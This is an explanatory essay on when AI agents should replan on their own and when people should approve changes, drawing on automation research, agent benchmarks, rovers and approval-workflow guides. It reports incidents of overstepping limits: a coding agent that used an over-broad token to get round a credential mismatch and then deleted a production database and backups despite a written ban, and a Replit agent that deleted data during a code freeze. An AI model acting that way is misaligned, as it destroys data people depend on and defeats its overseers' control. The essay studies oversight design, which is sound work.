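# Human Approval and Autonomous Replanning in AI Agents: Which Decisions People Should Keep

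## Plans, replanning and the human's place in the loop

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. It works through a task in many steps, some of which go wrong. When a step goes wrong, the agent can change its plan and carry on, or it can stop until a person has approved, amended or rejected the new plan. A firm that uses an agent can also let it make some changes on its own and require approval for others. This choice affects how much work the agent finishes, how much harm a mistake can do and who answers for the result.

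### A copy that fails at midnight

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. The firm has closed its order system until Monday morning, so that no record changes during the move. At midnight on Saturday the copy fails partway through. The error log points to a batch of damaged records, and the disk that holds both databases is nearly full. The manager who set the task is asleep. The agent has several ways to go on:

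- run the same copy again, in case the fault was a passing one;
- reorder the remaining steps, so that the undamaged tables go across first;
- use another copying tool, one that tolerates malformed entries;
- skip the damaged records and finish with the rest;
- delete the old table to free space;
- ask for wider permissions, such as access to the firm's other storage.

Left to itself, the agent picks one of these options and continues. A retry takes a few minutes, and if it works, the manager finds the job finished in the morning. Reordering the steps is about as harmless, provided no step depends on one that now comes later. Switching tools may also work, but the new tool may store dates or accented names differently, and the firm might not notice for weeks. Skipping the damaged records produces a database that looks complete but lacks some customers. The firm can repair it if somebody notices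 the gap while the old table still exists. Deleting the old table is much worse because at midnight it is the only full copy, and nobody can recover the records unless the firm has a separate backup.

Now suppose the agent must wait for a person. The manager reads its message at eight on Sunday morning and takes a minute to tell it to try again. The firm has lost eight hours of its weekend, and the agent takes the same step it would have taken without her. If she doesn't look at her phone until Monday, the order system stays shut while customers try to use it. But if the agent had been about to delete the old table, waiting would have saved the firm's records. The agent could instead call her at midnight, but then she would be half awake when deciding about a command she may not understand.

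Such a deletion happened in April 2026, when PocketOS, a small company whose software serves rental businesses, lost the live production database its customers depend on. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, founder Jer Crane says that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had met a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a test version of the system, and got past it by using an access token with much broader permissions than the task required. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30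 hours.

PocketOS had tried to keep this decision for a person. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Nothing outside the model enforced that instruction. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because Railway's interface let one call wipe a storage volume without confirmation and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Crane has an obvious interest in where the blame falls, and most of the published detail comes from him. Still, the two explanations are compatible, since the agent chose badly and no person or mechanism checked its choice before it took effect.

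Fortune (2025) reported a similar, earlier case in which an agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This account also comes from the user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who posted it on social media. Two such cases are not enough to estimate how often agents do this, because successful runs don't make the news. They do show that an agent can fail to ask first even when a written rule requires it.

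### What counts as a plan, and what counts as approval

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasizes control, describing them as large language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The difference affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when a human needed to take over, and hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how far the agent would go. Here, "agent" has the broad sense of an AI system that uses tools to act, however much or little it may do without asking.

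A plan is the set of steps that an agent intends to take towards a goal. For the database, the plan might be to count the old records, create the new tables, copy the data, compare the two databases, switch the order system to the new one, and only then delete the old table. Replanning means changing the remaining steps during the task because something failed or new information arrived. The midnight options involve very different amounts of replanning. A retry hardly changes the plan, but skipping the damaged records changes what the firm gets at the end, although the list of steps may look nearly the same.

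People can approve an agent's work at two points. In plan approval, a person accepts, edits or rejects the whole plan before the agent carries it out. The manager does this if she reads and approves the six steps on Friday afternoon. In action approval, a person accepts or refuses a single step, usually by choosing "allow" or "deny" when the agent requests permission to run a command.

Approving a plan is not interchangeable with approving individual actions. Someone who approves a plan sees the order of the steps but not the unexpected events that come up later, while someone who approves actions encounters those events one at a time, often without seeing the order. Deleting the old table, for example, was always part of the plan. As the last step, after the comparison has shown that every record arrived, it is routine cleanup. If the agent moves it forward to midnight to free space, the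 same command destroys the only complete copy. A permission prompt would show the manager the same text in both cases, and she could tell them apart only if she also knew what had already happened. Friday's plan approval covered the deletion only as the last step.

Authorised scope is the set of systems, data and money that the firm has permitted the agent to use for the task, and the recipients it may contact. This may differ from what the agent is technically able to reach. For example, the manager may have meant the agent to work on two databases but given it a password that opens twenty. At PocketOS, the task was in the staging environment, but the agent's token gave it access to production. A request for wider permissions differs from the other midnight options because granting it changes the limits on all the agent's later choices.

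### In, on and out of the loop

The common phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role while a system works. The loop is a control loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, chooses an action, acts, and senses again. Much of the current usage took shape in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does so without any human input or interaction.

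For AI agents, having a human in the loop means that the agent cannot proceed until a person has decided. A human on the loop watches while the agent proceeds by itself, and can interrupt. With the human out of the loop, the agent finishes without anyone in a position to stop it. Writers on automation do not all define these terms the same way. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, for example, uses "in the loop" for people who directly control the system, which involves much more than answering a prompt. The narrower sense is more useful here because the question is whether the agent must wait.

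A person is on the loop only if they can intervene in practice. Human Rights Watch counted weapons as "fully autonomous" when the human nominally on the loop had such limited supervision that they were effectively out of it. Likewise, if the manager could have stopped the database agent from her laptop but was asleep from midnight until eight, she was out of the loop for those hours. Even an engineer watching the PocketOS agent closely would have had only nine seconds to read the command, understand what it would delete, and intervene. When an action is both fast and irreversible (nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense, effort or harm), only a person in the loop has a real chance to prevent it.

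### Levels of automation

The idea that these arrangements form a scale predates language models and comes from research on underwater machinery. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, especially semi-autonomous systems that a person supervises instead of steering continuously. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels of automation because people at the time tended to describe systems as either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on which one to choose, but the same book notes that Sheridan and Verplank never set out to provide it.

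In the ten-level version that became standard, a person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

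The practical effect of a level depends on whether anyone is there to use the power it gives them. With the manager asleep, levels 5 and 6 lead to opposite results, though they look similar. At level 5, the agent waits for her until eight in the morning. At level 6, with a fifteen-minute window, it treats her silence as consent and removes the old table by a quarter past twelve.

Another weakness of a single ladder is that it assigns one number to a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each can be automated to a different level.

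The failed copy divides up this way. Gathering information means reading the error log, counting the rows that arrived and checking the disk, all of which the agent can do at midnight without asking anyone. Analysis means working out whether the damaged records or the full disk stopped the copy. The agent can do this automatically too, since a wrong diagnosis does no harm until somebody acts on it. The firm may want a person to make the decision, at least if the remedy is to delete something. Once the manager has decided, it makes sense to hand the work back to the agent, which is less likely than a tired human to mistype a table name. The firm could also automate the decision and leave the action to a person. For example, the agent might decide that the job needs a bigger disk, and a technician would then fit one.

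Even within the deciding function, the agent's autonomy can vary by option. The firm could let the agent choose to retry but forbid it to choose deletion. "How autonomous is this agent?" is therefore a poor question to ask about the database job, because the answer depends on which of the midnight options is being considered.

However, the four functions affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and doesn't just reduce their work. If the agent does all the gathering and analysis, the manager reads its summary instead of the log. If the summary describes the old table as a redundant copy, she may approve the deletion based on an analysis that nobody checked, and the decision is then only nominally hers. But a clear and accurate summary could give her more control than she would have had reading ten thousand lines of error messages alone. More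 automation in one function can therefore mean more human control in another, which the ladder cannot represent.

Current proposals for AI agents build on this work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only monitor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for firms that build their own agents, adopts these five levels, traces them to the 1978 and 2000 papers, and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

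The approver role is the most relevant to the midnight problem. Feng and colleagues would let the user specify beforehand when the agent must ask, but they leave open how to keep users from drifting into meaningless approvals and how an agent should recognise a consequential action that the user did not think to specify. The database example shows the second difficulty. A manager who writes "ask me before deleting anything" has covered the old table but not the skipped records, which leave some customers missing on Monday even though the agent deletes nothing.

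If she tells the agent to ask about everything, it could spend the night waiting for her to approve a retry. She needs to know which kinds of decision are worth delaying for a person's judgement, and whether there are some that a person should keep however long the delay.

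## How agents replan on their own, and what is lost when they must wait

How long the manager can leave the agent alone depends on how well it handles problems. Several research groups tested this in 2026, using a simulated robot arm, websites and collections of artificial tools. Agents that could change their plans usually finished more tasks than those that could not. But much of the gain came from simply trying again, and the agents often failed to detect problems.

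### The loop

An agent that replans makes a plan, acts, compares the result with what it expected, and decides what to do if the two differ. In outline:

```
plan = make_plan(goal, situation)

while the goal is not yet true:
    step     = next step in plan
    expected = what should be true after step
    result   = carry_out(step)

    if result matches expected:
        mark step as done
    else if the fault may pass and retries remain:
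        try step again
    else if the rest of the plan works with changes:
        plan = repair(plan, result)
    else if another route exists:
        plan = make_plan(goal, current situation)
    else:
        stop and report
```

An approval rule would add a pause after either of the two lines that change the plan.

Every later step depends on the agent correctly comparing the result it expected with the result it got, and this is easy to do badly. For the customer records, the agent might expect the new table to have as many rows as the old one. If it only looks for an error message instead of counting the rows, and the copying tool silently drops malformed entries, the agent will mark the step as done and move on with some customers missing.

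In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), Aghzal, Stein and Yao used a language model to make the comparison. After each group of clicks and searches, the model read the web page and judged whether the agent had reached its current subgoal. The researchers checked 50 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 41. A wrong judgment makes the agent either carry a failure into later steps or redo something it has already finished.

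Once the agent detects a fault that retrying doesn't fix, it can repair the plan or write a new one. The web agent that Aghzal and colleagues tested first judged whether its old plan could be saved. If so, it wrote only the remaining steps, and if not, it planned the whole task again.

Repairing a plan keeps finished work and changes less for anyone who read the original, but it can also keep the assumption that caused the failure. If the database agent repairs its plan by moving the undamaged tables forward in the queue, the plan still depends on both databases fitting on one nearly full disk. If the agent plans afresh, it might copy the data to another machine instead. But it could also drop something the old plan had right, such as comparing the two databases before deleting anything. The half-filled new table will also still be there, and if the agent plans as though that table were empty,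 it may copy thousands of customer records twice.

The last branch matters too. Sometimes no route exists, and then an agent that stops and explains why has done its job correctly.

### When to reconsider the plan

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, distinguish static plans, which the agent writes once and never revises, from dynamic ones. A dynamic planner can be reactive, replanning when it hits a problem, or proactive, reconsidering the plan at every step.

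A fixed plan is predictable and takes little computation. If the manager approves six steps on Friday, the agent will try those six steps on Saturday. But the plan breaks as soon as the situation differs from what the planner assumed. Replanning at every step lets the agent respond to changes that cause no error, such as another program starting to fill the disk halfway through the copy. But each step then requires an extra round of computation and gives the agent another chance to misremember what has already happened. Replanning only on failure avoids most of this extra computation and risk, but the agent then depends entirely on detecting failures.

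*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined these approaches. Its agent could ask for a new plan whenever progress stalled, and had to update its plan at steps 6 and 12 if it had not done so recently. Before the agent acted on any plan, the system checked the plan against a list of common planning errors, such as choosing a tool that cannot do the job. Wang and colleagues argue that correcting mistakes afterwards is inadequate when an action is irreversible, such as accidentally deleting an important file.

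In one of their examples, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on searches that returned error pages or irrelevant results. At step 15 it gave up on the live site and proposed to fetch a picture of the page's banner from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The check on the new plan showed that the agent's browsing tool could not retrieve images, so the agent read the text of the archived page instead. There it found a link to a glossary of the symbols, and it had the answer by step 18.

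A person responsible for approving that agent's plans would have had nothing to approve for 14 steps, because the agent kept to its original plan. Someone watching might well have told it to try the archive much sooner. So a rule that calls in a person only when the plan changes can miss an agent that should have changed its plan but hasn't.

### How much replanning gains

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *AEROS*, simulated a robot arm that had to prepare the materials, align a wrapper, wrap a dumpling and cook it. They made the alignment fail at random 30% of the time. The robot either followed a complete plan written at the start or replanned after every step. Over 100 trials of each, the fixed plan succeeded in 70% and replanning in 100%. Replanning took slightly more steps, 4.4 per trial instead of 3.7.

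However, the 70% is what the injected failure rate alone predicts. If one step fails 30% of the time and the robot cannot repeat it, 70% of the trials should succeed. The 100% is almost as predictable, because the system allowed up to ten planning cycles. If attempts are independent, the chance that alignment fails *n* times in a row is 0.3ⁿ, which is 9% for two attempts, 2.7% for three and about 0.2% for five. The experiment therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but it provides little evidence of how often replanning would rescue a task in a real kitchen or database, where nobody has set the failure rate in advance.

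Much of this may also not have been replanning in the usual sense. The planner used a set of rules, not a language model, to list the steps remaining from the current state. After a failed alignment, the new list therefore began with alignment, which amounts to a retry.

Qin and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate the two. They kept the plan fixed but let the robot retry failed steps and use recovery actions, such as resetting the wrapper before another attempt. Success averaged 94.3% over three tasks, against 100% for the full system, so replanning added less than six percentage points once the robot could retry and recover. When they removed the recovery actions but kept replanning and retries, success averaged 91.7%, slightly lower than with the fixed plan.

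This suggests that the firm can get much of the benefit of autonomy for the midnight copy from a retry, the least controversial option on the list. But the dumpling figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which isn't true of many real faults. If damaged records made the copy fail, every retry will fail too. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that failures in physical systems may be correlated in this way.

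PreFlect gives a better idea of what replanning adds to an agent that runs on a language model. Wang and colleagues tested their system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web searches, reading documents and reasoning over several steps. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the full system answered 58.18% of the 165 questions correctly, compared with 51.52% without dynamic replanning, a difference of 11 questions. Nine of these were at the easiest of the benchmark's three levels and one was at each of the two harder levels, although one would expect replanning to matter most in long and difficult tasks, where more can go wrong. Only one attempt at each question counted, so part of the difference may be luck.

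I would not read this as evidence that replanning is unimportant.

### Faults that the agent does not notice

In both experiments, the agent had a fair chance to see that something was wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated explicit faults from silent ones. They wrote 270 simulated tools for jobs such as looking up share prices, booking flights and sending emails, and built 400 tasks that chain several tools together. Each task ran once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 cases. Nine language models attempted them, with at most 25 steps per case.

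The faults vary in two ways. A visible fault returns an error message, while a silent one returns a correctly formatted answer that makes no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary fault affects only the first call to the tool, and a permanent one affects every call. The table gives the average share of faults the models recovered from when a prompt had warned them that tools might fail.

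| Fault | What the agent receives | Correct response | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | An error such as "service temporarily unavailable" | Try again | 81.4% |
| Visible, permanent | An error such as "tool permanently removed" | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38.1% |
| Silent, temporary | A plausible-looking wrong answer, once | Notice it and try again | 27.7% |
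| Silent, permanent | A plausible-looking wrong answer every time | Notice it, then use another tool or stop | 17.6% |

The two figures for silent faults come from subtracting the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report. Recovery here means responding correctly to the fault, even if the agent doesn't finish the whole task.

The warning that tools could fail made a large difference to some models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. With visible temporary faults, it completed 49% under the ordinary prompt and 75.5% with the warning. With silent temporary faults, the warning raised its completion rate from 5.75% to 27.75%, but it still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

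Having alternatives helped only up to a point. The models did best on tasks where one tool could directly replace another. When the alternatives were whole chains of tools that affected one another, the models did worse and wasted more calls on routes that led nowhere.

Better models will not necessarily be much better at recovering from failures. Among the six models with publicly available weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task completion, but only about 5 points in recovery. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the six models come from several developers and differ in much more than size. The percentages in the table will also soon be out of date. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a high score on ordinary tasks as proof that an agent handles failures well.

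An agent can follow the instruction "stop and ask me if something goes wrong" only when it knows that something has gone wrong. If the fault is silent, the agent usually neither replans nor asks, and the manager doesn't find out until a customer complains. The agent does notice a visible temporary fault, but a retry normally fixes it, and the manager has little to add.

A person could probably help most with visible permanent faults, where the agent responds correctly less than 40% of the time despite a clear signal that its current approach cannot work. Someone who reads "account suspended" may know of another account, or know that there isn't one and that the agent should stop. This is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues did not test people, and it assumes that someone is available to help.

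### Plans that work better and look less familiar

To approve a revised plan, a person has to judge whether it is any good. The study by Aghzal and colleagues gives some reason to think this becomes harder after replanning.

The researchers used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. Experts had already marked the essential points of each task, and the researchers turned these into short human plans of about three subgoals each. The agent, running mainly on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, wrote its own plan, tried to follow it, and could replan once if it failed.

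That single round substantially raised both the share of subgoals that the agent completed and its overall success, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. But the plans also moved further from the human ones. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plain-language plan fell from 60.6% before replanning to 56.1% afterwards, while the share of the agent's steps that corresponded to nothing in the human plan rose from 29.4% to 35.0%.

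This is probably because the agent had learned something about the website. A first plan describes how a site should work, as does a plan written by a person who hasn't tried it. A second plan can include a workaround for a menu that doesn't respond, which looks like a mistake to somebody who hasn't seen the menu fail.

Plans that work better may be harder for a reviewer to recognise as good. If the manager compares each new plan with the one she would have written herself, she may reject a useful detour because it is strange. But she can't approve every strange step either, because some are pointless. To tell the two apart, she needs to know what the agent found out, which a bare list of steps doesn't include.

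The evidence for this is indirect. No human reviewer took part, and the fall in exact matches is only 4.5 points. A language model judged whether the plans matched. The researchers checked by hand its judgments of completed subgoals and tasks, but they report no such check of its plan comparisons.

The agent also wrote plans in PDDL, a formal language in which each action has stated preconditions and effects. Exact matches with the human plans fell in PDDL too, from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps that were missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because agents repairing a plan were told to write only the remaining steps, so steps they had already finished could count as missing. But the plain-language agent had the same instruction and its missing steps did not increase, so this can't explain the whole rise.

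When Aghzal and colleagues gave the agent the human plans to carry out, it completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go straight to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. Roughly one action in six took place outside the website the task was about, and so may also have been outside the agent's authorised scope. A stronger model would presumably do better, but a manager who approves a sound plan still knows little about whether the agent can execute it.

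### Loops and lost progress

So far replanning has looked useful, though less useful than the headline figures suggest. Zambrano and colleagues found a drawback. They selected 158 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites that includes an online shop and a map. Five models without a separate planning step had failed these tasks in all 25 attempts. The researchers then gave three models five attempts at each task, either with a fixed plan or with a plan the agent rewrote at every step.

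They report two numbers for each arrangement. The achievement rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five attempts. Consistency is the share of attempts at those solved tasks that succeeded. Multiplying the two gives the overall success rate. For example, an agent that solves 10% of the tasks at least once, and succeeds in half of its attempts at those, has a success rate of 5%.

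The next table compares rewriting the plan at every step with following the most similar fixed plan, a numbered list of subgoals. In each row, one model did both the planning and the acting.

| Model | Rewritten plan: achievement | Rewritten plan: consistency | Fixed plan: achievement | Fixed plan: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1% | 42% | 5.1% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 5.1% | 55% | 2.5% | 85% |
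| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% | 39% | 5.7% | 53% |

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that fixed plans are more consistent. Two of the three models here support this, and the third, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a tie. Fixed plans in other formats did better in some cases. For instance, GPT-4.1 mini's consistency rose to 75%, with no change in achievement, when its fixed plan was written as a short narrative.

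But with Qwen and Gemini, the agents that rewrote their plans solved more tasks at least once. Their overall success rates were also slightly higher than with the fixed lists, at 2.8% against 2.1% for Qwen and 3.7% against 3.0% for Gemini. Those differences are too small to mean much. The consistency figures are fragile too, since Qwen's 85% is based on about four tasks. The setups also differed in another way. A separate planner wrote the fixed plans, while a single agent both planned and acted when plans could change. Some of the inconsistency may come from giving one agent both jobs.

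The recorded failures are more informative than the percentages. In one task, the agent had to reduce the price of a product by 10%. It calculated the new price correctly and typed it in, but instead of saving, it reduced the new price again, and kept doing this until it ran out of steps. In another, it had to find the walking time between two universities. It filled in the form, wrongly assumed that it had already pressed the "Go" button, and waited for results for the rest of the run.

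In both cases the agent had lost track of which steps it had finished, and rewriting the plan at every step gave it repeated chances to make that mistake. A fixed list would have included "reduce the price" only once, but the error would still have been possible, because an agent can lose its place in a list too.

The price example also shows why success rates understate the danger of a loop. The agent never saved the price, so the shop lost nothing. If it had saved after every reduction, ten rounds would have cut the price by about 65%, and each step would have looked like the task the user had set. A limit on the number of attempts would have stopped this without a person watching.

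### Waiting for Earth

In all these experiments, the agent could act as soon as it had a new plan. None of them measured what happens when it must wait for a person to approve the plan. The dumpling robot planned five times per trial on average, so a person approving each plan would make about five decisions about one dumpling, mostly to confirm that nothing had changed. Besides the money and staff time this would require, the delay can affect the task itself, and these effects are clearest outside software.

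NASA's Mars rovers cannot consult anyone in real time. A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions, so even an instant answer arrives at least six minutes after the question. The wait is usually much longer because operators generally send a rover its instructions once per Martian day. A rover that stops at an unexpected obstacle in the morning may lose the rest of the day's drive.

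People on Earth choose the Perseverance rover's destination, but the rover plans much of its own route. Its navigation software, AutoNav, photographs the ground ahead, maps the hazards and picks a path around them, updating the path as new ground comes into view. In *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023), Verma and colleagues, a team led from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, report that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. The longest distance it drove without human review was 699.9 metres. Opportunity, an earlier rover, covered 2.4 kilometres with autonomous evaluation in 14 years.

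These figures show how far the rover could go without waiting, but not how much slower it would have been if a person had approved each change of route. Perseverance has better cameras and computers than Opportunity and drove over different ground, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. A fair comparison would need the same rover on the same terrain with and without that approval, and no mission is likely to spend time on that.

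AEGIS, a second JPL software system, lets the rover Curiosity choose which rock to examine after a drive, following its scientists' description of what they want. The scientists haven't yet seen the rover's new surroundings, so without AEGIS they would have to make it wait for them or point its instrument blindly. Francis and colleagues, in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), report that AEGIS picked the most desired kind of material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain. They estimate that blind pointing would have done so about 24% of the time.

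In both cases people choose the goal and delegate a narrow decision about how to reach it. They also set limits in advance. If the rover tilts too far or its wheels slip too much, it stops and waits for instructions from Earth. This may waste a day, but that is better than tipping over. The firm could do much the same during the eight hours when the manager is asleep, by letting its agent retry and reorder steps but making it stop before it deletes the old table.

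### Two contradictory instructions at Überlingen

Unlike a rover, an aircraft in flight can't stand still while it waits for instructions. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after a person and a machine gave contradictory instructions.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre. TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers, and the controller on duty that night could not see its instructions to the crews.

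Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in its 2004 report. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he did not know that the Boeing was descending too.

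The planes collided just below 35,000 feet because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either source of instructions would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The controller had not told the Boeing to descend, so under the controller's instructions alone it would have stayed about 1,000 feet above the point where they met.

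The crews had no consistent rule for whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two disagreed. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave the controller's instructions more weight. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

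This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a human instruction should always override a machine's. The controller had older information than TCAS and didn't know what the other crew was doing, and nobody had time to tell him. But the rule gives TCAS precedence in only one kind of emergency, for a choice between a few manoeuvres, and the authorities had tested and certified TCAS for that purpose. An agent with a failed database copy has many more options, some irreversible, and it can usually stop safely.

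The part of the rule that carries over is that everyone knows beforehand whose instruction counts and when control returns to the person. Suppose the manager wakes at three, sees the midnight error message on her phone and tells the agent to restart the copy. If the agent has already switched to another tool and is halfway through, her instruction could result in two copies writing to the same table. Before she steps in, she needs to see what the agent is doing, and the agent needs a rule for whether to finish, pause or undo that work when her message arrives.

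## How people approve, amend or reject an agent's plan

The firm can have the agent stop at certain points and wait for the manager's answer, so that she has a say without having to watch all night. For example, the firm might require a person's approval for any step that leaves data out. If the agent proposed at midnight to finish the copy without the damaged customer records, it would then have to wait for her answer.

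### From proposal to answer

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's cloud platform, sets out the sequence in working code. The developer marks the tools that need approval. When the agent calls one of them, the surrounding software records the tool's name and the exact values the agent would pass to it, then pauses before the tool runs. The software keeps this record in permanent storage, along with a log of completed calls, so the agent can shut down overnight and resume where it stopped. The manager sees the pending action in a list, with buttons to approve or reject it.

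If she approves, the software runs the agent's program again from the beginning, using the logged results of completed calls instead of repeating them. When it reaches the approved call, it runs that call for the first time and continues. Without the log, a restarted agent might send the same email twice.

The manager's approval covers one call, but some systems also let her approve a pattern so the agent doesn't have to ask next time. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises developers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to limit such permissions to a specific command, form of input or resource. For example, the manager could let the agent skip records with unreadable dates in this one table. If she let it skip any record anywhere, she would no longer control what data it leaves out.

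If she rejects the step, somebody still has to decide what to do instead. Cloudflare's software lets her attach a reason, which can matter more than the rejection. An agent that receives only a "no" may try to reach the same goal another way, such as by replacing the damaged records with blank ones. Adding "we bill these customers on Monday" rules out blank records too, because it shows that the customers' details are still needed.

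She may also want to change the proposal. In one arrangement AWS describes, the agent hands the whole call to the firm's application, which can alter the values before running it. The manager could tell the agent to put the damaged records in a separate table for repair. But a later step checks that the two databases have equal numbers of customers, so it would then report a fault unless someone revised it as well.

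### No answer, or a late one

Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a more senior person after 24. Another sample times out after seven days. With the first two settings, the manager would get a reminder at four in the morning, and her boss would be alerted at midnight on Sunday, a few hours before the order system should reopen. The firm needs to base these times on the task's deadline.

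If the time runs out, AWS recommends a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking is clearly right for deleting the old table, but less clearly so for a half-finished move, because the order system stays closed while the move is blocked. A better fallback might be to reconnect the order system to the old database, which the manager can approve on Friday, while she is awake. The agent can also copy the undamaged tables while it waits overnight, as long as her answer wouldn't change that work.

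A different problem with late approval is that the proposal may be out of date. It describes the situation at midnight, but the manager approves it at eight. By then a colleague may have repaired the damaged records, in which case the agent will leave out customers it could have copied, or another program may have filled the rest of the disk.

Cloudflare's replay method makes this worse in one respect, because the log that prevents the agent from repeating completed actions also returns old measurements. If the agent's program checked the free disk space at midnight, it will get the midnight figure again when it is replayed at eight.

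The obvious remedy is to save the facts the proposal depends on and check them again just before the approved step runs. Databases often do something similar by giving each record a version number and refusing an update if someone else has changed the record since the user opened it. The agent should go back to the manager if the number of damaged records has fallen from 200 to zero, but it can carry on if the free space has changed by a few megabytes. The firm has to decide which changes are large enough to require fresh approval. Neither Cloudflare's guide nor AWS's includes such a check, so a developer who follows them could build an agent that acts on an outdated approval.

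### Four places for a person to step in

The table compares approving a single step with three other ways a person can control an agent's work.

| When the person steps in | What they can see | What they can't see | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts, on the whole plan | How the agent understood the task, the order of the steps, and what is missing | What the agent will run into, and how it will carry out each step | Everything |
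| Before a single action | The exact command, just before it runs | Often the steps that led to it, and those that will follow | That action |
| During work, by interrupting | Actions and results as they appear | Whatever happened while they were looking elsewhere | The remaining steps |
| After work, on the result | The actual outcome, including errors nobody predicted | Side effects elsewhere, and often how the agent got there | Only what they can undo or redo |

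Magentic-UI offers all four. It is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people use the prototype for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium.

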